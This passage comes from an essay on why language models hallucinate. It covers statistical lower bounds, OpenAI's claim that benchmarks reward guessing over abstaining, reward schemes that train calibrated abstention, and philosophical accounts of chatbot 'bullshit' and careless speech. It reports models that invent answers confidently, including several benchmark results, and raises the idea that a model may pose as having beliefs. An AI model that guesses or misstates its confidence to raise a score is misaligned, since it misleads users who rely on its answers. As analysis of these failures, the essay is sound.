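3. The model has no way to tell which of these new statements are true. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so only about 1 in 365 will be right.
4. The expected error rate is 20% × 364/365, or just under 20%. If the model generates 1,000 birthday statements, about 200 will be false.

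The 20% is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the total number of statements, including repetitions. If the text gave the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 of them ten times each, it would contain 8,200 statements and the singleton rate would be only 2.4%.

The count of 200 matters because it indicates how many other birthdays the text never mentioned. The model will not necessarily get those 200 wrong, since it saw them and could have learned them.

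The full theorem subtracts some corrections. For *n* training documents, and with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here the hallucination rate is the share of false statements in what the model generates, unlike the AA-Omniscience measure. With only 1,000 statements, the last correction is 22 percentage points, which exceeds the singleton rate. The correction for the number of falsehoods is even larger, because it is small only when there are many more than 364 wrong dates per person. The birthday example therefore illustrates the reasoning, but this version of the theorem provides no guarantee for it.

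Kalai's 2025 paper with OpenAI colleagues gives a version of the lower bound on errors that suits birthdays better. This version also covers questions from users and training text that includes "I don't know". With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate must be at least about 18%, minus any miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that no theorem this general could prove a much higher minimum. They described a simple program that memorises the training facts and mixes in random new statements. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

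### What the calibration theorem leaves open

The bound varies with the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches state something that appears nowhere else, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of its lunch stories. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, in other publications, on authors' CVs and in indexes, so the theorem does not imply that models must invent references, though they often do. Kalai and Vempala suspect that this happens because a model has to fit a huge number of facts into a limited number of parameters. They also see no statistical reason for errors in summaries, because software could check a summary against its source.

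The simplest form of the theorem assumes that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. Real facts are less arbitrary. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and make fewer errors.

The theorem also needs an assumption about how often each unseen fact would appear in further text. *Innovation* (2026) restates that, without this assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the number of training documents exceeds about |*U*|/*K* − 1, where |*U*| is the number of unseen statements and *K* is the number of true ones. For birthdays, with 365 possible dates per person, that happens after a few hundred documents.

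Developers can also reduce hallucination by giving up calibration. Kalai and Vempala caution that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce errors by making a model's output less like its training text. The 2025 OpenAI paper argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been through pretraining. Its counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated, since real text contains far more than sums and chemical symbols. The paper attributes the persistence of hallucinations in finished chatbots largely to tests that reward guessing.

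This refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It is less reassuring about general-purpose assistants, because the program avoids errors by refusing nearly every question people would want to ask. Retrieval is a better compromise, since a model that can look up an obscure birthday doesn't have to guess or abstain. The theorem does not cover facts that a model reads after training.

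### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) drew a broader conclusion about an imagined world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. They counted a model as hallucinating if it gets any question wrong, however much training it receives. They proved that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is a set of correct answers for which every model on the list hallucinates.

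The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century. Write down all the models and all the questions, and record what each model would answer. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
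| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an endless list. The list can include every stage of each model's training, so more data does not help. In a second version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

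The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers after the models are fixed, specifically to make them fail. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. That step needs more support, because the theorem does not show that birthdays, court rulings or drug doses follow a pattern designed to defeat the models. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) also object that this definition of hallucination is far too strong, which makes the impossibility easy to prove. For example, no one can reliably predict the next digit of an arbitrary sequence of 0s and 1s from its start, but people would not normally call that failure a hallucination.

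The questions that a model cannot answer correctly may also be very odd. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the diagonal argument with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces fails the test, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too, although a sensible person would reply that the request is impossible to fulfil.

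Xu and colleagues give some practical examples, all tasks that need more computing time than a model has. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. If the length is 20, there are 1,048,576 strings. This limits a model working alone, but a chatbot that can run a short program could produce the list quickly.

They accept two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, though one that answers even a single question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. They also write that their theorem about individual models does not apply to models that use search engines, databases or other tools, because these supply information beyond the training examples. But a model with a calculator is still a computer program, so one can construct a set of correct answers that the combination fails to match. Retrieval still helps, because someone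 who had the correct answer may have written it down. The theorem also gives no error rate, so it is compatible with frequent errors or extremely rare ones.

### Breadth and falsehood

Kalavasis and colleagues at Yale University studied a conflict between avoiding falsehoods and covering everything that is true. In their setting, a program sees random examples of valid sentences and has to generate new ones. It has a list of possible rules for what counts as valid, but it isn't told which rule is correct and sees no examples of invalid sentences. The program is consistent if, given enough examples, it generates only valid sentences. It has breadth if it can generate every unseen valid sentence.

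Suppose, for example, that the correct rule is either "all whole numbers from some lowest number upwards" or "all whole numbers, however negative". After a long series of examples, the lowest number is −1,000. If the program generates −1,001, that number may be invalid, but if it never goes below −1,000, it may leave out infinitely many valid numbers. More valid examples can never prove that the broader rule is wrong. The program could avoid mistakes by generating larger and larger positive numbers, but then it would lack breadth.

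Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most interesting lists of rules, no program that writes one token at a time can be both consistent and broad. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown in 2024 that consistency alone is possible for any list of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The standard is so strict that a program counts as inconsistent if it gives even one false sentence a probability of one in a trillion. Nearly all language models give some probability to every sentence, so they would fail even if nobody ever saw them make a mistake. Yona and colleagues describe the result as proof that pushing hallucinations below a critical rate requires a drastic loss of variety, but the theorem contains no such rate. Kalavasis and colleagues left open the question of how much breadth a model must lose for a given reduction in errors.

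Abstention avoids the conflict by giving up breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a more promising solution. If the program sees invalid examples as well as valid ones, it can eventually achieve both goals for any set of rules that can be put in a numbered list. In the number example, learning that −1,001 is invalid would be enough. Human feedback in post-training provides this kind of information, so they call their result "not a dead end". However, the theorem requires feedback that eventually covers every possible falsehood, and real feedback covers only a small share of them.

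### Errors that almost never come up

Some authors have treated the diagonal argument as a prediction about how models behave in practice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof that every model fails on infinitely many questions and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model is wrong on infinitely many questions, and prove a slightly stronger version of that result. But they show that errors can still be rare, because the questions in an infinite set may together come up very rarely. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but its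 users meet an error only about once in a million questions.

They then proved that, with enough correct training data, a model's probability of error can be made as low as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. The proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers. The program does not need to cover very long questions, because they are rare. There are finitely many shorter questions, so a large enough set of examples will almost certainly include all the common ones.

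The amount of data needed is enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also proved that no method could avoid this kind of growth without making assumptions about language. They think real models need less data, because real language has patterns that a model can exploit. They wanted to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people see in practice. If hallucinations are a practical problem, they argue, the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

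This is a convincing reply to the diagonal argument, but it does not refute Kalai and Vempala. Suzuki and colleagues consider what happens as the amount of correct data grows without limit, while the singleton rate describes what is missing from the data a developer has. If the facts and questions stayed the same, more data would eventually reduce the share of missing facts, but that could take a very long time. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows. New facts also arise every day, such as what people ate for lunch.

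### What "inevitable" means for a user

These theorems rule out a guarantee that a model can answer every possible question correctly. They do not show that any given answer is likely to be wrong, and none of them gives an error rate for a particular chatbot. They are also consistent with error rates that keep falling, and with a narrow system that makes no errors at all.

Kalai and Vempala's result is the most useful for deciding which answers to check, because it links the risk to how often a fact appears in writing. A question about Einstein's birthday carries almost no risk of this kind, but the risk is high for a local councillor whose birthday appears in one old newspaper, or nowhere, unless the chatbot finds a source or declines to answer. The 20% in the birthday example is an average weighted by how often the training text mentions each person, so someone who mostly asks about obscure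 people should expect a much higher error rate.

Developers also can't blame the theorems for many of the errors that have embarrassed AI companies, such as citations of invented court cases and journal articles. Published cases and articles usually appear in many documents, and software can look them up in a database before a chatbot cites them.

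## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

The theorems about pretraining don't explain why finished chatbots still make things up, because post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of inventing a fact such as someone's birthday. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to score well produce models that guess. The paper combines this argument about incentives in post-training with a theorem about pretraining. A revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), added experiments.

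### From judging statements to producing them

The theorem connects generating statements with an easier-looking task, which the paper calls "Is-It-Valid": given a statement, decide whether it is valid. A model that generated only valid statements would already have separated them from the invalid ones, so one could use its probabilities to judge statements. It follows that a model whose probabilities are a poor guide to validity must also generate errors. The proof makes this precise as follows:

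1. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors.
2. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
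4. Count how often it misjudges an item.

The result is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the share of the model's generated statements that are errors.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how much of the model's output and how much of real text consists of statements that the judge accepts. Pretraining pushes it towards zero.

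If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the error's weight in the test. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model still has to generate rejected statements, as a group, as often as they occur in real text. Few rejected statements are valid, so most of the ones it generates are false.

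Suppose that real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 possible errors. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and, for each of the other 20 people, spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each of those dates gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the 20 correct ones. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%, slightly below the model's actual error rate of 19.9%.

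The errors in this example come from missing facts, as in Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem about facts that appear only once. The new theorem also covers models that are badly suited to a task. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chooses each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't choose "her mind" for one and "his mind" for the other. If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. A better model would fix this error, but it still couldn't supply a birthday missing from its training text.

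As with the earlier theorem, post-training can reduce errors below this minimum by making the model less calibrated, so there must be another reason why errors persist in finished chatbots.

### Why a model tuned for tests will guess

Students who don't know an answer in an exam often guess, because a blank earns nothing. Most tests of language models work the same way, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so its expected score is higher than if it abstains. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, however uncertain the model is. This also holds for a model that can search the web, since a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing.

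If two models know the same facts, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on every such test. Most people would still rather rely on the one that abstains. Developers compare versions of a model by these scores, and choose training data and methods that raise them. In its post for general readers, OpenAI concedes that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations", but claims that they encourage developers to build models that guess.

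Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a "fair" reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. A reply of "I don't know" would probably count as unhelpful.

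### Stating the price of a mistake

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a user wants an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. At a 75% threshold, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 40% confident, its expected score from guessing is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so it should abstain. Without the penalty, the expected score would be 0.4 points.

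| Threshold | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score if 40% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the Nature version.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. One of two proposals Kalai and colleagues add is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains more does best under some penalties, and one that guesses more does best under others. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well under all of them by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

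They also want the popular tests of mathematics, science and programming to adopt such penalties. Specialised hallucination tests already exist, but a developer who improves a model's score on one of them may lower its score on the popular tests.

### Two OpenAI models on one test

OpenAI illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, its test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are derived from them.

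| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Even the newer model was overconfident by the stricter standards. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

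Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Nature paper. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models to make their best guess if unsure. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.2% right, so the older model's lead disappeared. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given without the instruction, which suggests that it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

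The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that scoring made o4-mini guess. The comparison does suggest that the incentive is weaker than the theory implies, because OpenAI released the more cautious model when nearly all popular tests still rewarded guessing. A developer can therefore reduce guessing without waiting for the tests to change.

### Why a developer might reject a remedy

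The Nature paper also examined how scoring could discourage developers from using a known remedy, in which a model answers each question twice. If the two answers agree, the model gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The paper reports a February 2026 test of four leading models on the SimpleQA questions. The wrong-answer figures below are approximate because they come from the paper's rounded scores.

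| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

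When the questions stated a penalty, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. Scores also improved at a penalty of zero, but in that case the researchers had replaced abstention with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. Stating the penalty made them abstain more often, but still far too rarely.

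### Training that rewards abstention

A more direct test of the theory is to train the same model twice and change only the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with two small models, one of them Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

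In one version, a right answer earned +1 and anything else, including abstaining, earned −1. If a group of answers contained only false answers and abstentions, they all scored the same, so the model learned nothing from it. If the group also contained a right answer, abstaining scored below average and became less likely. Abstention therefore never became more likely, and its rate soon fell to almost zero. In the other version, "I don't know" earned 0, more than a false answer but less than a right one.

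These are Llama's average results on four tests of factual knowledge, with documents supplied by retrieval:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reward with a zero for abstaining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The new reward produced about 8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward. That is an improvement overall if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Without retrieval, the right-or-wrong reward made hallucination worse, raising wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the new reward cut them to 20.5%.

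This is strong evidence that a reward can teach a model to guess, at least in small models. It doesn't show how much public leaderboards influence the rewards that large developers choose.

### Training that rewards accurate confidence

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to state its confidence with every answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence, but only −0.01 if given with 10%. A model with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.16 if it states 40% confidence and −0.09 if it states 90%. They proved that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

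A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 20,000 questions that required combining several facts, with some of the supporting paragraphs removed so that it would often lack evidence. Calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward.

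On six tests unlike the training questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. Discrimination also improved, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.50 (chance level) after ordinary training. An error of 0.21 is still large, so the calibration learned in training only partly transferred to these tests.

Someone must still decide how to use a model's confidence figures. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 0%. Software could withhold those answers, but the figures would not help users who ignored them.

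### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

The 2025 paper suggested that a single model could adjust to any threshold stated in the question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model directly to do this, using that paper's wording and a new random threshold for each question. The model failed to learn this and abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often when mistakes carried no penalty.

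Rewards for stated confidence, similar to those of Damani and colleagues, worked better. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as the much larger Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This supports OpenAI's claim that recognising the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than extending that knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer that it doesn't know, whereas a model that has learned some has to work out how confident to be.

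*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traces the failure to a detail of the training method. The software adjusts the score of each answer in a group of answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the spread of the scores. If half of the answers are abstentions, which score 0, and half are wrong, the adjusted scores are +1 for abstaining and −1 for being wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one when a group has only two different scores, and most groups during training had only one or two.

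He and colleagues dropped the division. Without it, very large penalties could dominate training, so they also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly later. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. That share is still below the 90% requested, but the result refutes earlier suggestions that a single model might be unable to serve users with different tolerances for error.

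### Whether the scoring has changed

Some developers and test makers have begun to count wrong answers against models. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which the Nature paper cites, gives a net score that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience, which also penalises them, among the ten tests in version 4.0 of its main ranking. The test remains one of nine in version 5.0.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

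These changes fall well short of the reform that the OpenAI paper called for. As Raschka explains in *aa intelligence index*, version 5.0 of the ranking has four categories that count for 25% each, so a single test can determine at most a quarter of the total. Version 4.0 also included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues still described accuracy as a dominant measure and noted that companies often quote it for SimpleQA, although the test's designers had not intended this.

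Not all of OpenAI's later models show the caution its paper recommends. The website Live in the Future lists a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience for GPT-5.5, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This means that when GPT-5.5 didn't answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

### Would users accept more abstention?

One objection is that tests are not the only source of the incentive. Human ratings also shape models in post-training, and if people prefer confident answers, models will learn to give them regardless of how leaderboards score them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats human feedback as a separate cause of hallucination and notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them. This shows that people may reward something other than truth, although preferring agreement is different from preferring confidence.

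The commercial version of this objection is that customers would leave an assistant that kept answering "I don't know". An assistant would probably give that answer less often in everyday use than on SimpleQA, because the benchmark's questions are much harder than most everyday requests. A developer could also set a higher confidence threshold for answers where a mistake would do more harm. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a false figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. But they concede that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. The developer then has to choose a threshold for them, and may choose a low one to keep them satisfied.

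A model can also express doubt without refusing to answer. Wu and colleagues trained a version that gives a full answer and marks the claims it is unsure of, so that an app could highlight them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining leave out such answers. The categories also don't distinguish a small mistake from a dangerous one.

### Penalties need a signal to work with

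Some models guess even when they are allowed to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names. The instructions allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models gave that answer 66% of the time overall, but the share of invented species they described ranged from 0.5% to 92%, depending on the model. The best result came from gpt-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models.

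A penalty can help a model only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If it is equally confident in both, a higher penalty will make it withhold the same proportion of each. A study by He and colleagues found something close to this on a version of SimpleQA, where their 4-billion-parameter model knew only about 5% of the answers. The model abstained more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. On average, the share that were right fell 38 percentage points short of the threshold, compared with 39 points after ordinary training.

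He and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. Missing knowledge explains why the model could not answer correctly, but a model that detected the gap would have abstained. On mathematics problems, where the model could work towards an answer, the same training removed many wrong answers before it removed many right ones.

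## The view that the fault is indifference to truth

Some philosophers see the same fault in a chatbot's true answers as in the false ones that Kalai and his co-authors treat as the problem. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow argue that a chatbot produces all its answers without concern for whether they are true. They reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system is trying to describe the world and sometimes misperceives it. According to Times Higher Education, the paper had more than 400,000 reads soon after publication.

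### What Frankfurt meant by bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed bullshit in a 1986 essay, which came out as a book in 2005. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and his co-authors give the example of a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable. Some of what he says may be correct, but he would have said it even if it were false.

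Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt wrote, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts but does try to deceive people about "his enterprise". The student, for example, pretends to report what he knows. Frankfurt considered bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because a liar at least recognises that the truth matters.

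### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Developers design ChatGPT to produce text that resembles human writing. True sentences are often likely ones, because people are right more often than chance, but the program selects for likelihood.
3. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't. If it has none, it has no intention of telling the truth.
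4. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that they are about being convincing rather than accurate.
5. In both cases ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, so its output is bullshit.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" applies this conclusion to what it calls soft bullshit, which involves no attempt to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit does involve such an attempt, as when a student who hasn't done the reading pretends to have done it. The paper suggests, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too. It compares ChatGPT's training to artificial selection, such as breeding animals for chosen traits. Some philosophers think selection can give its products a purpose, and in this case the product is a program that seems like an ordinary conversation partner. If this purpose counts as an intention, ChatGPT is trying to pass for something that has beliefs to share.

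One objection to this view is that a rock has no concern for truth either. Proponents of the view answer that a rock doesn't produce meaningful sentences that look like statements of fact, and that nobody designed it to be convincing.

### Why fewer errors would not be enough

On this view, a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time has the same fault as one that is wrong 10% of the time, because each produces its true and false sentences by the same process. Hicks and his co-authors accept that a chatbot can be much more accurate than chance, but so can a human bullshitter, since some truth makes bullshit more convincing. They conclude that people should be wary of relying on any of a chatbot's output.

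A practical argument for this view is that people's trust in a speaker depends on more than the speaker's record of accuracy. When a doctor states a dose, the patient assumes that she has some reason for it and would correct herself if she found a mistake. A chatbot's confident tone encourages the same assumption, even if nothing in the system justifies it. Greater accuracy could make the problem worse, because users might stop checking the answers.

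However, people rely on instruments that have no concern for truth. A thermometer's reading is useful because it changes when the temperature does. As with Bender's claim that chatbots are right "by chance", the important question is whether the answer depends on the facts. Calling every answer bullshit also doesn't help users decide which ones to check, whereas Kalai and Vempala's work at least indicates that answers about facts rarely mentioned in writing are more likely to be wrong.

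Hicks and his co-authors also argue that the word "hallucination" encourages developers to try the wrong remedy. It suggests that the system misperceives the world and needs better information, but they wrote that attempts to provide this through databases and search engines had failed. This claim was too strong, since retrieval reduced errors in the Stanford test of legal tools.

### Confabulation

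The technology journalist Benj Edwards proposed the term "confabulation" in 2023. In psychology, a person confabulates when they fill a gap in their memory with something convincing, without intending to deceive anyone. Applied to chatbots, the word implies that the fault arises where information is missing. It doesn't blame the model, and it suggests either supplying the missing information or training the model to detect the gap and abstain.

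Hicks and his co-authors object that this term makes false answers sound exceptional, when the model produces true answers the same way, by predicting the next token. They also dislike borrowing another term from human psychology, a drawback that Edwards acknowledged.

They are right that the procedure is the same, but the probabilities differ. A model gives nearly all its probability to one date for Einstein's birthday and spreads it over many dates for Adam Kalai's. "Confabulation" describes this difference well. It is a poor description of copied myths, where the training text supplied a wrong answer, and of errors in summaries, where the input contained the correct information.

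Edwards was also concerned that talk of hallucinations may let companies blame the model for errors they should answer for themselves. "Confabulation" has the same weakness, because it too describes something that happens to the model.

### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for output that lacks appropriate care for truth. They hold the companies that provide the models responsible, since they regard care as something only humans can have. The carelessness comes from the companies' decisions, such as how much weight to give accuracy compared with helpfulness or profit.

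An output counts as careless speech if it answers a request for facts, an average user would reasonably take it as true, and it has at least one of these defects:

- it contains a false or invented statement;
- it relies mainly on one viewpoint where several are well established;
- it omits context that readers need to interpret it correctly;
- it gives no sign of uncertainty where the evidence is thin;
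- it lacks references, or gives references that it isn't based on;
- it misreports the source it cites.

Carelessness is much broader than hallucination, because an answer can be careless even if every sentence in it is true. Wachter and colleagues think that subtle errors and omissions do more harm than blatant inventions, since only an expert is likely to notice them. One of their examples is fairly blatant, though. In December 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but Bing described a scandal and linked to a real Financial Times article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

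The breadth of the definition makes it harder to apply. Almost any short answer omits some context, and they accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an output is careless. Abstaining is not always safe either. They warn that a model that refuses to discuss historical violence against an ethnic group could help erase that violence from the record.

### The proposed duty to tell the truth

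Wachter and colleagues searched European Union law for existing duties that would cover careless speech. They found few, and most were limited to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. Defamation law protects people's reputations, but a slightly wrong account of a historical event may not damage anyone's. The EU's Digital Services Act has rules on misinformation, but they apply to services that host other people's content, while a chatbot generates its own. The obligations of archives and libraries to keep accurate records seemed a better model, because people increasingly use chatbots to look up facts. The most promising precedent they found was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

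They therefore propose a new legal duty for companies that provide language models. Companies would have to reduce careless speech, align their models with reliable sources through open and democratic processes, and draw on a wider range of sources. Despite the paper's title, the duty would not require every answer to be true. The University of Oxford (2024) explained that the duty would include being open about training data, fine-tuning, and the limitations of models, and building in fact-checking and confidence scores.

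Such a duty is easier to defend than a ban on false statements, which no general-purpose model could obey. It also gives companies a reason to accept changes that drive customers away, such as having models express doubt more often. But someone would have to decide which sources are reliable, and the proposal would give that decision legal force on disputed questions. Requiring a range of sources reduces this danger, though it could also lead models to present a settled question as open.

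### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it "believes", which here means the probability it assigns to a statement in a separate multiple-choice question. (How well such probabilities reveal what a model represents internally is a separate issue.) The formula is:

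Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation, over many statements, between the model's belief and its claim, with a claim counting as 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it.

Suppose a sales chatbot gives a 90% probability to each of two product features and 10% to each of two others. If it asserts the two likely features and denies the others, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one likely feature and one unlikely one, and denies the other two, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the likely features and asserts the unlikely ones, *r* is −1 and the index is 0. In the last case, the chatbot is lying systematically, and as Frankfurt pointed out, a liar has to pay attention to the truth. A model that sincerely asserts false beliefs also scores low, because the index measures whether its claims depend on its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are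 correct.

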